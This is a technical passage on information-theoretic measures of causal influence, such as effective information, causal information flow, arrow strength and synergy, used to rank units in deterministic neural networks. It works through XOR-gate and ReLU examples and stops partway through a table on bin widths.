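Applying the definition of EI directly to one unit gives a better score. The experimenter runs the network on an actual input, holds the other units in the layer at their values for that input, imposes each state of the chosen unit with equal probability, and treats the joint state of the next layer as a single effect. The unit's score is the resulting EI averaged over inputs. Two identical copies downstream count only once because they are part of the same joint state. In the gate example, with the other input equally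 likely to be 0 or 1, an AND input scores 0.5 bits and an XOR input scores 1 bit. The calculation also takes little compute, because a deterministic network needs only one partial run for each state on each input. With 8 bins and 1,000 inputs, each unit needs 8,000 partial runs.

This version misses the influence of inputs that back each other up. If both inputs of an OR gate are 1, changing either one alone has no effect, so both score 0 in that context. Only a joint intervention that sets both to 0 would reveal their influence. The score also still gives every state equal weight. If a unit has 8 bins and stays in the lowest one on almost all real inputs, seven-eighths of the weight in its score comes from states it rarely takes.

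## Causal information flow and the strength of a connection

Causal information flow gives little weight to states that a unit rarely takes. Effective information draws the imposed values from a uniform distribution, whereas Ay and Polani draw them from p(x), the unit's distribution in the running system. Their basic flow, I(X→Y), is therefore I_q with q(x) = p(x).

In the ReLU example with C held at 0, only state 3 has a different effect from the others, so the flow is 0 if the unit never reaches 3 in the running system. A flow of 0 therefore doesn't prove that X cannot affect Y. Ay and Polani describe their measure as covering the "visible" contribution of a causal effect.

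Only the weights come from the running system. The flow also depends on how the mechanism would respond to combinations of values that never occur. In Ay and Polani's earlier example, units A and B both copy a fair coin and an output copies A, so the flow from A with B imposed is 1 bit. They also consider a variant in which the output would be random if A and B disagreed, which would produce the same observations but a flow of 0.31 bits. With a trained network, an experimenter can find out how the mechanism responds to such combinations by overwriting the activations.

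### Imposing other variables

The flow from X to Y imposing a further variable V is

I(X→Y|do(V)) = Σ_v p(v) Σₓ p(x|do(v)) Σ_y P(y|do(x),do(v)) log₂ [ P(y|do(x),do(v)) / Σₓ′ p(x′|do(v)) P(y|do(x′),do(v)) ]

Here p(x|do(v)) is the distribution of X when the experimenter fixes V at v, and the experimenter draws the imposed values of X from it.

The switch to p(x|do(v)) matters a great deal in a deterministic network. If V is the network's input, fixing it leaves each unit X with a single possible value, so the flow imposing the input is 0 for every unit, as the conditional mutual information was. If V is the rest of the unit's own layer, fixing it leaves the unit's distribution unchanged, because units in the same layer don't affect one another. The flow is then the entropy of the effect when X follows its natural distribution, averaged over settings of the other units.

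In *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, Lizier and Prokopenko (2008) computed causal information flow in a cellular automaton, a deterministic system made of a row of many cells. Each cell is 0 or 1, and all cells update at once, each according to its own state and those of its two neighbours. Under rule 54, the flow from a cell to its right-hand neighbour was 0.523 bits when they imposed the neighbour's other inputs. Uniform weights would give 0.5 bits, because the first cell affects its neighbour only when the cell on the neighbour's other side is 0. The two values are close, so the choice of distribution makes little difference here.

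Lizier and Prokopenko compared the flow with transfer entropy, which was only 0.080 bits. Transfer entropy is an observational measure of how much one variable's state helps predict another, beyond what the other's own past predicts. In the automaton's regular background, where the cells repeat a fixed cycle, transfer entropy was close to zero because each cell's past was enough to predict its future. The flow stayed high there, since changing a cell would still have changed its neighbour. It was about as high as in the gliders, the moving patterns that researchers associate with the automaton's computation, so a map of causal influence doesn't necessarily show where the interesting processing happens.

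### Five postulates for the strength of an arrow

Janzing and colleagues approached the problem from the other end. They wrote down what the strength of an arrow in a causal diagram should satisfy, and then built a measure to fit. Their postulates are:

- P0 (Markov condition): if a set of arrows has zero strength, deleting those arrows leaves a diagram that is still consistent with the joint distribution. Consistency means that each variable, given its remaining direct causes, is independent of everything it does not affect.
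- P1 (mutual information): if X → Y is the entire system, the strength of the arrow is I(X;Y).
- P2 (locality): the strength of X → Y depends only on how Y responds to its direct causes and on the joint distribution of those causes. It makes no difference how that joint distribution came about, or what Y goes on to affect.
- P3 (a lower limit): the strength of X → Y is at least I(X;Y|Z), where Z stands for all of Y's other direct causes.
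- P4 (heredity): if a set of arrows has zero strength, so does every subset of it.

Janzing and colleagues consider these properties natural, but don't claim that every reasonable measure must have them. P1 already involves a choice of distribution. They could have used channel capacity, the most information that X could send under any distribution, but preferred X's actual distribution because it reflects the changes that occur often.

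### Cutting the wire

To measure the strength of X → Y, imagine the arrow as a wire that carries X's value to Y. The experimenter cuts this one wire and leaves the rest of the system alone, so X keeps its actual value and continues to affect everything else as before. The loose end leading to Y now needs an input. The experimenter supplies an independent copy, X′, drawn from p(x). This is the only distribution that someone with access to the wire alone could observe. If Z stands for Y's other direct causes, the joint distribution after the cut is

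P_cut(x,y,z) = p(x,z) Σₓ′ p(x′) P(y|x′,z)

The arrow strength is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the original joint distribution from this one, D(P‖P_cut).

Janzing and colleagues give the example of a vaccine that often fails in elderly people, who are also more eager to get it. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection corresponds to handing out the same number of doses at random, regardless of age or intention. The arrow's strength measures how much this changes the relationship between people's age, their intention to get vaccinated and whether they become infected.

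In a neural network, the experimenter can take unit X's activation from a run on another, randomly chosen input and pass it to one downstream neuron Y, while every other neuron receives the original activation. If the network is deterministic, the formula for arrow strength simplifies to the average of −log₂ r over all runs, where r is the probability that a randomly drawn replacement leaves Y at its original value in that run. The strength is 0 bits if replacements never change Y, and 1 bit if they change it half the time in every run. It can't exceed the entropy of X, because r is never smaller than the probability of drawing X's original value again.

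To cut several arrows, the experimenter replaces the input along each arrow with a random draw from that input's own distribution, independent of the other draws. Suppose X and Z are fair bits that are always equal, and Y is their XOR, so Y is always 0. With independent draws, Y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives the pair of arrows a strength of 1 bit. If the two draws were always equal to each other, Y would still always be 0, and cutting both arrows would seem to have no effect.

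### An XOR gate with correlated inputs

A small example shows how far the measures can disagree. Let Z be a fair coin, let X be a copy of Z that is wrong one time in ten, and let Y be the XOR of X and Z. Y is therefore 1 only when X differs from Z, so its entropy is 0.469 bits.

The causal information flow from X to Y is 0 bits. Z remains a fair coin whatever value the experimenter imposes on X, so Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Observing Y without Z therefore reveals nothing about the imposed value.

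With Z imposed, the flow is 0.469 bits. X now determines Y completely, but X varies little because it agrees with Z nine times out of ten. The flow equals the entropy of X's errors, all of which reaches Y.

The arrow strength is 1 bit. After the cut, the gate receives a fair coin flip, independent of Z, instead of X. In every run, this replacement has an even chance of leaving Y unchanged, so −log₂ r is always 1. Arrow strength measures how much the gate's behaviour depends on receiving the actual X rather than a typical value of X.

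Janzing and colleagues prove that arrow strength is the sum of two parts:

D(P‖P_cut) = I(X;Y|Z) + D(P(Y|Z)‖P_cut(Y|Z))

The first part, here 0.469 bits, is the dependence that an observer could detect. The other 0.531 bits come from the change in Y's distribution given Z, where the probability that Y = 1 goes from 0.1 to 0.5. This second part is 0 if X and Z are independent.

Both versions of the flow violate the postulates. Without imposing Z, the flow is 0 bits, below the minimum of 0.469 that P3 requires. Imposing Z raises the flow to that minimum but violates P2. If Z copied X instead of X copying Z, the gate and the joint distribution would be the same, but the flow from X imposing Z would be 1 bit, because fixing Z would no longer restrict X. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose. The source of the agreement between X and Z matters for measuring how much X adds to what it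 received from Z, but not for studying the gate.

If X copies Z with fewer errors, the flow with Z imposed shrinks, to 0.081 bits at an error rate of 1% and to 0 for an exact copy. The arrow strength stays at 1 bit. With an exact copy, Y is always 0, so deleting the arrow from X would not contradict any observation. But Janzing and colleagues point out that without this arrow, the gate would not output 0 for both values of Z. An exact copy is also the usual case in a deterministic network, where Z is the input and X is a hidden unit.

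### Redundant units

Units in a trained network are often correlated because they respond to the same features of the input, and the choice between flow and arrow strength can then reverse a ranking. Schamberg and colleagues prove that when X affects both Z and Y, the flow from X to Y with Z imposed and the strength of the arrow from X to Y average the same divergences with different weights. The flow weights each pair of values by p(x)p(z), as if X and Z were independent, while arrow strength uses the actual joint probability p(x,z). The same holds for two units in one layer, since fixing one leaves the other's distribution unchanged.

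Suppose units A and B both detect a feature that appears in 10% of inputs, and they always agree. The downstream neuron might act as an AND gate or an OR gate.

| Downstream gate | Flow from A, imposing B | Strength of the arrow from A |
|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.047 | 0.332 |
| OR | 0.422 | 0.137 |

The causal information flow from A to the OR gate is about nine times the flow from A to the AND gate, but A's arrow to the AND gate is more than twice as strong as its arrow to the OR gate. The flow calculation usually pairs A with a B that is off, in which case A has no effect on the AND gate and fully determines the OR gate's output. The arrow strength calculation keeps A and B in agreement and replaces only the value A sends to the gate. When both are on, which happens in 10% of runs, this replacement nearly always switches the AND gate off, and each such run contributes 3.32 bits. The OR gate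 would stay on because of B, so only runs in which both are off contribute to the strength of A's arrow to it.

Even arrow strength gives each unit 0 when enough units are redundant. In an example from Janzing and colleagues, an encoder sends copies of one fair bit along several wires, and a decoder takes a majority vote. With three wires, cutting any one doesn't change the output, because the other two still agree. Cutting two gives a strength of 0.415 bits, and cutting all three gives 1 bit. The strength of a set can therefore exceed the sum of its members' strengths, and a ranking of single connections would put all three at the bottom.

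Ay later revised causal information flow to handle a different problem, an input that has no effect but is correlated with one that does. His version groups states of an input that have the same effect on the output for every value of the other input, then computes the information from these groups. If the output copies A and ignores B, all of B's states form one group, so B gets 0 bits and A gets the full bit, however closely they agree. The revision doesn't help with XOR, because no two states of an input have the same effect. The flow from X given Z is still the ordinary conditional mutual information, which is 0.469 bits when one input copies the other with a 10% error rate and 0 when the copy is exact. In most networks, nearly every unit has at least a slight effect downstream, so the revision would also change little at fine resolution.

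Arrow strength has its own drawback as a score for units because it applies to connections. The strengths of arrows to different targets add up, so a fair bit with 100 exact copies downstream gets 100 bits. Treating the next layer as a single variable reduces this to 1 bit. Schamberg and colleagues object that arrow strength also can't measure a total effect when pathways cancel. For example, a birth control pill may raise the risk of thrombosis directly while lowering it by preventing pregnancy. If the two effects cancelled exactly, the pill would have no total effect on the risk and the causal information flow from the pill to thrombosis would be 0, but P4 would still require a positive strength for the set of arrows involved.

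### Causal information gain

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024) prove in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain* that causal information gain can be negative, because an intervention can make Y less predictable than it was in the undisturbed system. In the XOR gate, X usually agrees with Z, so Y has an entropy of 0.469 bits without intervention. Setting X to any fixed value removes this agreement and makes Y equally likely to be 0 or 1, which raises its entropy to 1 bit. The gain is therefore 0.469 − 1 = −0.531 bits.

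The gain also violates the data-processing inequality, the rule that a later variable in a chain can't contain more information about the source than an earlier one. In Simoes and colleagues' counterexample, relettered here, X affects M, which affects Y. X takes two values with equal probability. The first makes M equal to 1 or 2 with equal probability, and the second makes M equal to 3. Y indicates only whether M is 3. Without intervention, the entropy is 1.5 bits for M and 1 bit for Y. If the experimenter always imposes the first value of X, M still has 1 bit of entropy, but Y has none. The gain is therefore 1 bit for Y but only 0.5 bits for M, which comes earlier in the chain.

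Simoes and colleagues designed the gain to measure control over an outcome, so neither result is an error. Controlling whether M is 3 is easier than controlling M's exact value. But a negative score makes little sense as a grade of relevance for a unit that strongly affects the output.

### Intrinsic causal contribution

Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions*, credit a variable only with what it adds to the information it inherits. In their railway example, a delay to train A delays train B, which delays train C. The intrinsic contribution of B is the delay that B adds, excluding any it passes on from A.

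The definition writes each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

X_j = f_j(causes of X_j, N_j)

The noise terms are independent of one another. Substituting these equations into each other expresses the target Y as a function of the noise terms alone. If the terms in a set T are already known, the contribution of X_j to Y is the further reduction in uncertainty from learning N_j:

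H(Y|N_T) − H(Y|N_j, N_T) = I(N_j;Y|N_T)

This contribution depends on T, so the final score is a Shapley value, which averages the contribution over every order in which one could learn the noise terms. The scores for all the variables add up to the entropy of Y.

In the XOR example, Y is 1 exactly when X fails to copy Z correctly. X gets the full 0.469 bits for these errors, and Z gets 0. If X always copies Z exactly, its noise term is constant and has no entropy, so X's score is also 0.

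The same argument applies to any deterministic hidden unit, however complicated its function. Its noise N_j is constant and so has no mutual information with anything, whatever else is known. Every term in the average is therefore 0, and the input variables get all the credit. This happens because the proposed intervention redraws a variable's own noise while preserving its usual dependence on its causes. A deterministic unit has no noise to redraw, so the intervention leaves its value unchanged.

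Leaving the input out of the model and treating its variation as noise in the hidden units can give a single hidden unit a nonzero score. But two hidden units that respond to the same input would usually have correlated noise terms, which the definition does not allow. Janzing and colleagues acknowledge that a variable's score depends on whether the model includes its ancestors.

### Unique and synergistic effects

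XOR is also the standard example of synergy, an effect that two causes have only in combination. Partial information decomposition, an older approach, splits the information that two sources have about a target into redundant information (available from either source), unique information (available from only one) and synergistic information (available only from both together). Yang, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality*, apply the idea to EI. Maximum-entropy interventions make the sources independent, and they prove that the redundant part is then 0. For two sources A and B, this leaves

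EI(A,B→Y) = EI(A→Y) + EI(B→Y) + synergy

where the EI of each source alone is its score while the other is also random. For XOR, the unique parts are both 0 and the synergy is 1 bit, however often X agrees with Z in the running system.

For a single output neuron, this synergy equals Marrow and colleagues' feedforward integrated information. The two differ when there are several outputs, because Yang and colleagues treat the outputs as one joint target. This avoids the double counting that gave a neuron with two exact copies downstream a negative score, so that neuron's synergy is 0. Yang and colleagues prove that the synergy is never negative in a discrete system.

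The decomposition also works for groups of units. Yang and colleagues show that splitting a group into its members adds exactly the synergy within that group to the total, so one can measure the synergy between whole modules without first scoring every unit. But redundancy is absent because of the interventions, and its absence is not evidence of how the network behaves on real data. Two detectors that always agree and feed an OR gate are completely redundant in practice, yet the decomposition gives them the same scores as the inputs of an AND gate.

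### Choosing a measure for a deterministic network

The XOR gate shows which measures still work when the noise disappears.

| Measure of X's influence on Y | X copies Z with 10% errors | X copies Z exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Causal information flow | 0 | 0 |
| Causal information flow, imposing Z | 0.469 | 0 |
| Arrow strength | 1 | 1 |
| Causal information gain | −0.531 | −1 |
| Intrinsic causal contribution | 0.469 | 0 |
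| Unique effective information | 0 | 0 |
| Synergy between X and Z | 1 | 1 |

Intrinsic causal contribution is unsuitable for hidden units, although it can still divide credit among a network's inputs. Causal information gain isn't a good fit either, since it rewards units for making the output predictable. Causal information flow gives a usable score when the experimenter imposes the other units in the same layer, rather than the input or nothing at all. (Causal information flow has also served as a training objective for methods that generate explanations.)

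Arrow strength, with the next layer as a single target, comes closest to measuring how much a unit matters on the inputs the network actually receives. It keeps each run's real context and needs only replacement activations from other runs. Its main weakness is redundancy, which means groups of units have to be cut together. Synergy identifies units that work in combination, but requires a joint intervention on every group tested. A layer of 1,000 units has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three, so an exhaustive search soon becomes impractical.

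## How the choice of distribution changes the ranking of units

One can isolate the effect of the intervention distribution q on the ranking of units by changing only q in the interventional mutual information I_q, while keeping the context, resolution and effect variable fixed. Comparing the earlier measures doesn't isolate this effect because they differ in several ways at once.

Suppose units A and B have four states each. In unit A, states 1, 2 and 3 have the same effect, and state 4 has a different one. In unit B, states 1 and 2 share one effect, and states 3 and 4 share another. Because the network is deterministic, each unit's score is the entropy of the distribution over its two effects.

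| Probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 (uniform) | 0.811 | 1 |
| 1/6, 1/6, 1/6, 1/2 | 1 | 0.918 |
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 (natural, first dataset) | 0.469 | 0.881 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 (natural, second dataset) | 0.971 | 0.881 |
| Best distribution for each unit (capacity) | 1 | 1 |

The network is the same in every row, but the ranking is not. (The two datasets are invented, and for simplicity both units have the same natural distribution in each.)

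A two-way split has more entropy the closer its two groups are in weight. Let d = q(4) − q(1) − q(2). The weights of A's two groups differ by |d − q(3)|, and those of B's groups by |d + q(3)|. If q(3) > 0, A outranks B exactly when d is positive, that is, when state 4 is more likely than states 1 and 2 together. If q were drawn uniformly at random from all distributions over the four states, B would outrank A with probability 3/4.

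The two units' scores can differ by as much as the scale allows. If q puts half its weight on state 3 and half on state 4, A scores 1 bit and B scores 0. If q instead splits its weight equally between states 1 and 3, A scores 0 and B scores 1 bit. Reversals like this need at least three states. In a fixed context, a two-state unit passes on either all of the imposed randomness or none of it, so changing a shared q can't reverse the ranking of two such units.

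The second distribution in the table comes from regrouping the states. Hoel takes a four-state system with A's partition and merges the three equivalent states into one. He then gives the two resulting states equal probability, which spreads half the weight over the three merged states, and the score rises from 0.811 bits to 1. He calls such a gain causal emergence. But merging doesn't have to change the distribution. In *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions* (2024), the distribution over the original states determines the distribution over the merged ones. Under that rule the merged state keeps its probability of 3/4, and the score stays at 0.811. The extra 0.189 bits come from resetting the distribution, so a "uniform" score depends on which states the experimenter counts separately. (Continuous activations make this worse, because they have no natural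 list of states to count.)

### Actual and potential influence

Janzing and colleagues distinguish the factual influence of a cause from its potential influence. Mutual information under the distribution that actually occurs measures the first, and channel capacity measures the second:

C = max_q I_q(X→Y)

Capacity seems to remove the problem, because the experimenter doesn't have to pick a distribution and the score doesn't change with the data. In a deterministic network with a fixed context, a unit with k different effects has a capacity of log₂ k, so there is no need to search for the distribution that maximizes the score.

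This makes capacity a coarse measure of how much a unit matters. If the effect variable is a yes-or-no decision, capacity shows only whether a unit matters, since every unit that can change the decision scores 1 bit and every other unit scores 0. A unit with 256 states, only one of which changes the decision, gets the same score as one whose states are split evenly between the two decisions. Under a uniform distribution, the first unit would score 0.037 bits and the second 1 bit.

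Averaging the capacity over inputs makes the scores somewhat more graded. For a yes-or-no decision, the average is easy to interpret: it is the share of inputs on which some value of the unit would change the decision. But it allows a different distribution for each input. In the earlier ReLU example, the capacity is 1 bit when the other input C is 0 and 1.585 bits when C is 1, so the average is 1.29 bits if the two cases are equally common. If both cases must use the same distribution, the highest possible average is 1.27 bits.

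Janzing and colleagues object to capacity on the practical grounds that it is sensitive to values that rarely or never occur, whose effects may be hard to estimate from sparse data. This problem matters less in a network, where an experimenter can impose a rare activation as easily as a common one. That still leaves open whether rare activations should count as much as common ones.

Suppose a binary unit switches on for one input in 1,000 and changes the network's answer whenever it does. Its capacity is 1 bit, but its score under the natural distribution is 0.011 bits. The natural-distribution score suits someone who wants to know which units account for the network's ordinary variation in behaviour, while capacity suits someone worried about what the unit could do on unusual inputs.

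Philosophers of biology have argued about a similar ranking, namely whether genes are more specific causes than other mechanisms in the cell, such as alternative splicing, which joins pieces of a gene's transcript in different ways. *Measuring Causal Specificity* applied its measure to coding DNA and other factors in a simple model of mRNA production. Weber (2017), in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, argues that attempts to single out genes can survive the difficulties that *Measuring Causal Specificity* raised. Whoever is right, a claim that one cause is more specific than another is incomplete unless the distribution is specified.

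### What every distribution agrees on

In a fixed context, the same units score zero under every distribution q that gives each state some probability (full support). I_q is an average of Kullback-Leibler divergences, which are never negative, so it can be zero only if every divergence with positive weight is zero. When q has full support, every divergence has positive weight, so a score of zero means that all the unit's states have the same effect in that context.

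Simoes and colleagues dispute a claim from the philosophy of science that causation is equivalent to non-zero specificity, and they are right for their own measure, causal information gain. In their counterexample, with numbers filled in, Y equals 1 with probability 0.9 when X is set to 0, 0.1 when X is set to 1, and 0.9 without any intervention. (Their appendix gives the same distribution for both interventions, but their equations lead to the two used here.) The entropy of Y is 0.469 bits in all three cases, so the gain is 0 even though X affects Y. Under a uniform q, I_q is 0.531 bits. The equivalence fails for the gain because the gain compares only entropies, whereas I_q compares the distributions themselves.

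Two units, U and V, can sometimes be ranked without choosing q. Suppose they have the same list of states and receive the same q. Then U scores at least as high as V under every q exactly when U's partition refines V's, meaning that any two states with the same effect in U also have the same effect in V.

The proof takes two steps. If U's partition refines V's, U's effect determines V's effect, so

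H_q(U's effect) = H_q(V's effect) + H_q(U's effect | V's effect)

and the last term can't be negative. If U's partition doesn't refine V's, some pair of states has one effect in U but two different effects in V. Giving each of those states probability 1/2 yields 0 bits for U and 1 bit for V. Moving a very small amount of weight to the other states changes the scores only slightly, so V also wins under some distribution with full support.

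This explains why A and B swap ranks. Neither partition refines the other, since states 1 and 3 have the same effect only in A, and states 3 and 4 only in B. A third unit, D, with the groups {1, 2}, {3} and {4}, refines both. It scores 1.5 bits under the uniform distribution and 1.459 under the second distribution in the table, and it scores at least as high as A and B under any shared distribution.

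Most pairs of units are harder to order. Four states can be partitioned in 13 ways, excluding the partitions for units with no effect and for units whose every state has a different effect. In only 18 of the 78 possible pairs of these partitions does one refine the other. Two different partitions with the same number of groups never refine each other. A yes-or-no effect variable divides the states of any unit that can change it into two groups, so two such units either tie under every q or rank in different orders under different choices of q.

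The result is also limited because it requires a shared list of states. State 3 of one neuron corresponds to state 3 of another only by convention, such as numbering equal bins from lowest to highest, so the result is most useful for comparing a unit with itself, for instance in two contexts or with two effect variables. One example is the rule that a score can't rise from one variable to a later one on the same path, which holds because the earlier variable's partition refines the later one's.

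Information theorists call this kind of comparison the "more capable" ordering, which Körner and Marton introduced. *Comparison of Channels* (2016) defines one channel as more capable than another with the same inputs if it gives at least as much mutual information for every input distribution. *Orders between channels and implications for partial information decomposition* (2023) describes the ordering as being about the mechanism rather than any specific distribution. For deterministic channels, the ordering reduces to refinement.

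*Universal Polar Codes for More Capable and Less Noisy Channels and Sources* (2013) compares the "more capable" ordering, in which one channel gives at least as much information about the input as another under every input distribution, with two other orderings. A channel is a degraded version of another if its output can be reproduced by processing the other's output. A channel is less noisy than another if it gives at least as much information about every variable that affects the output only through the input. All three orderings coincide for deterministic units, because each requires one unit's partition of the inputs to refine the other's, which makes the second unit's effect a function of the first's, but they can differ when there is noise. A deterministic unit whose context varies looks noisy if the experimenter averages over contexts before comparing units, and comparing partitions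 is then not enough.

There is a close parallel in computer security. *Algebraic Foundations for Information Theoretical, Probabilistic and Guessability measures of Information Flow* (2011) represents a program as a partition of its secret inputs, since an attacker who sees the output learns which group the secret belongs to. It proves that one partition refines another exactly when an entropy-based ordering holds for every distribution of the secret. Such a guarantee is useful to security engineers because nobody knows which secrets the attacker will face.

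When neither partition refines the other, one can still ask how far the scores might reverse. *A Quantitative Version of More Capable Channel Comparison* (2024) calls a channel more capable "with advantage η" if adding η bits to its mutual information always brings it at least level with the other channel. For deterministic units, the smallest sufficient η has a simple form. Let m be the largest number of V's effects that occur within a single group of U. Then V can never beat U by more than log₂ m bits, because

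H_q(V's effect) − H_q(U's effect) ≤ H_q(V's effect | U's effect) ≤ log₂ m

V reaches this limit when q is spread evenly over one state for each of those m effects, since U then scores 0.

For example, let U and V have eight states. U gives each state its own effect, except that 7 and 8 share one, while V gives one effect to odd states and another to even states. Under a uniform distribution, U scores 2.75 bits and V scores 1 bit. The only states that V separates and U does not are 7 and 8, so V can never outscore U by more than 1 bit, while U can outscore V by up to 2 bits. For units A and B, the limit is 1 bit in both directions, which is uninformative because neither can score more than 1 bit anyway.

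### How far a score can move

Another guarantee concerns small changes of distribution. Let M be the largest value of q′(x)/q(x) over all states x. Then

I_q′(X→Y) ≤ M × I_q(X→Y)

To see why, write r for the effect distribution under q and r′ for the one under q′. Measuring the effects under q′ against r instead of r′ gives

Σₓ q′(x) D(P(Y|do(x))‖r) = I_q′(X→Y) + D(r′‖r)

The last divergence can't be negative, so the sum on the left is at least I_q′. Replacing each q′(x) in that sum with M × q(x) can only increase it and gives M × I_q, so I_q′ is at most M × I_q. The argument doesn't assume determinism, so it also covers noisy effects.

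If no state's probability changes by more than a factor of 1.2 when a researcher switches datasets, each unit's score also changes by at most a factor of 1.2. At worst, the higher of two scores falls by that factor and the lower rises by it, so a unit whose score was more than 1.44 times another's stays ahead. Units with closer scores may change order.

For the first two distributions in the table, the largest ratio is 2 in one direction and 1.5 in the other, so only a lead of more than a factor of 2 × 1.5 = 3 is guaranteed to survive the switch. B's lead of a factor of 1.23 under the uniform distribution does not survive it.

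With a uniform q over n states, M can't exceed n, so effective information is always at least 1/n of the channel capacity. For deterministic units, the gap is much smaller than this bound allows. With eight bins and a fixed context, the capacity is at most about 1.84 times the effective information. This maximum occurs when seven bins have the same effect and the eighth has a different one, which gives a capacity of 1 bit and an effective information of 0.544 bits.

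The bound is weak when a unit is in one state for most inputs, as many ReLU units are. If the lowest of eight bins has a natural probability of 0.93 and each of the others has 0.01, the largest ratio of natural to uniform probability is 7.44, and the largest ratio of uniform to natural is 12.5. Their product is 93, so the bound guarantees that a lead survives a change of distribution only if the lead is very large. If some state never occurs naturally, the second ratio is infinite, and the bound cannot guarantee that any lead survives.

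### States the network never visits

Uniform noise imposed on a whole layer mostly produces combinations of activations that no real input would. A layer of 100 binary units has about 1.27 × 10³⁰ joint states, but a dataset of a million inputs can produce at most a million of them. Nearly all the weight in the layer's effective information is therefore on states that don't occur in the data.

This matters because ordinary training adjusts a network according to its answers on the training inputs. Suppose two binary units, L and R, agree on every real input, and a later unit outputs 0 when both are 0 and 1 when both are 1. The later unit could be computing AND, OR, a copy of L or a copy of R. All four functions give the same answers on the data, so the data don't determine which one the network learns. But if an experimenter randomises L and R independently, L's score depends on the function.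 It is 0.311 bits for AND or OR, 1 bit for a copy of L, and 0 for a copy of R.

Effective information correctly describes the later unit, which does implement one of the four functions. But the differences between those functions do not affect any answer the network gives on the data. A researcher who used the score to explain those answers would therefore rank units partly by behaviour that never occurs on these inputs.

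Using the natural distribution for L alone doesn't avoid the problem. If L is 0 on half the inputs, drawing its value from that distribution while leaving R at its real value still makes the two disagree half the time. Causal information flow with R imposed and arrow strength both involve such combinations. Ruling them out would require drawing L only from runs in which R has its current value. L then has only one possible value and scores 0, the same result as ordinary observation. When units are perfectly correlated, any intervention that could distinguish their effects has to create a state the network never reaches on its own.

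Comolatti and Hoel use a neglected house plant to illustrate the problem with uniform weights. A friend promises to water the plant but doesn't, and it dies. It would have lived if either the friend or the Queen of England had watered it, and a uniform distribution treats the two interventions as equally likely. They consider the uniform distribution reasonable once a model contains only sensible possibilities, as with logic gates or neuronal connections. In a trained network, however, choosing sensible units doesn't guarantee that the combinations of their values are sensible.

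The natural distribution also has drawbacks. Comolatti and Hoel object that it would make a light switch's causal power over a bulb depend on how often someone in the house uses the switch. Under this distribution, a system that has settled permanently into one state would also show no causation. For a network, the dataset plays the role of the person in the house. Switching from the first dataset in the table to the second reverses the ranking of A and B, even though the weights stay the same.

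Units in the same network usually have different natural distributions as well, and the guarantee from refinement then fails. Under a shared distribution, unit D can't score below B. But D would score only 0.16 bits if it spent 97% of its time in state 1 and 1% in each of the others, while B would score 1 bit if its own states were equally common. The ranking would then reflect how much each unit varies as well as what the network does with the variation.

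Capacity does not depend on the dataset, but it can still give weight to states that never occur, because it uses whichever distribution maximises the score. It also compares units under different distributions of interventions. A reaches its capacity only if half the interventions impose state 4, and B only if half impose state 1 or state 2. Both conditions can hold at once only if state 3 has probability 0.

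Comolatti and Hoel also propose a local distribution, which is uniform over the states within a given distance of the current one. In their example, states are strings of bits and distance is the number of bits that differ, so the states within distance 1 of 001 are 001, 101, 011 and 000. This excludes the most distant states, but not every unvisited state. For example, changing L while R stays the same alters only one bit, but no input produces the resulting combination.

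Local distributions can also reverse rankings, depending on the units' current state and on the maximum distance the experimenter chooses for interventions. In the example of units A and B, distance is the difference between state numbers. When both units are in state 4, interventions within a distance of 1 use states 3 and 4, so A scores 1 bit and B scores 0. When both are in state 2, the interventions use states 1, 2 and 3, so A scores 0 bits and B scores 0.918. The averages over all four starting states, weighted equally, are 0.48 bits for A and 0.46 for B. With a maximum distance of 2, the averages are 0.64 bits for A and 0.96 for B.

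Comolatti and Hoel applied a dozen measures of causation to a simulated system with eight states and found that the measures behaved similarly under observational, uniform and local distributions. They tested how the measures respond as a system becomes noisier or as more of its states lead to the same outcome, and most of the measures rose with determinism under all three distributions. But determinism is always at its maximum in a trained network with a fixed context, so agreement about the effect of noise is weak evidence of how the units would rank.

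## Continuous activations: range, scale and resolution

Most of the units in the examples so far have had a short list of states. A real neuron's activation can take any value in some interval, and without noise this makes the interventional mutual information infinite. Chvykov and Hoel write that "infinite precision leads to infinite information". Suppose a unit X has the effect Y = 0.8X, and an experimenter imposes values of X drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A measurement of Y that reveals which half of the range X came from gives 1 bit. Revealing the quarter gives 2 bits, and revealing the eighth gives 3. Without noise, the measurements can always be made finer, so the total has no limit.

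Every unit with a continuously varying effect gets the same infinite score, so a ranking needs some limit on precision. The computer running the network sets a very loose one: a unit stored as a 32-bit number has at most 2³² values, which caps its score at 32 bits. *Information Bottleneck* points out that one could treat the stored values as discrete states and calculate the information exactly. However, the result is largely uninformative unless the network stores each activation in only a few bits, because very few states merge at high precision.

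If the effect variable is the network's final decision, the score is finite at any precision, because the decision has only a few possible values. The experimenter therefore doesn't have to choose a resolution, but the score still depends on the range of the noise. Suppose a unit switches a yes-or-no decision when its value exceeds 0.25. Under uniform noise from 0 to 1, the two decisions have probabilities 1/4 and 3/4, and the unit scores 0.81 bits. It scores 0.54 bits if the noise runs from 0 to 2, and 0 bits if it runs from 0 to 0.25.

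Randomising the other inputs and averaging over them before computing the score can also keep it finite. If Y = X + C, and X and C are both uniform between 0 and 1, C acts as noise and X scores only 0.72 bits, however precisely one measures Y. If C's range is a tenth as wide, X scores 3.39 bits. This noise probably explains why, in the supplement to Mattsson and colleagues' paper, EI_parts for a layer of 30 neurons feeding 30 others settled at about the same value once there were enough bins. The other 29 inputs acted as noise in each neuron's score. The EI of a whole layer has no such noise, so it generally has no finite limit as the bins shrink.

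### Bins

Sorting activations into bins is the simplest way to limit precision. If a unit's effect rises steadily with its value, halving the width of the effect's bins adds about 1 bit to the score. Two such units gain the same amount, so the difference between their scores stays the same. Mattsson and colleagues found something similar for single connections between neurons, where the number of bins changed the height of the EI curve but not where it rose and fell.

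Finer bins raise the score less for units that are flat over part of their input range, so changing the bin size can change the ranking. Suppose two units each receive noise X, uniform from −1 to 1, and the effect is ReLU(X) for one and 0.1X for the other.

| Width of the effect's bins | ReLU(X) | 0.1X |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.02 | 2 |
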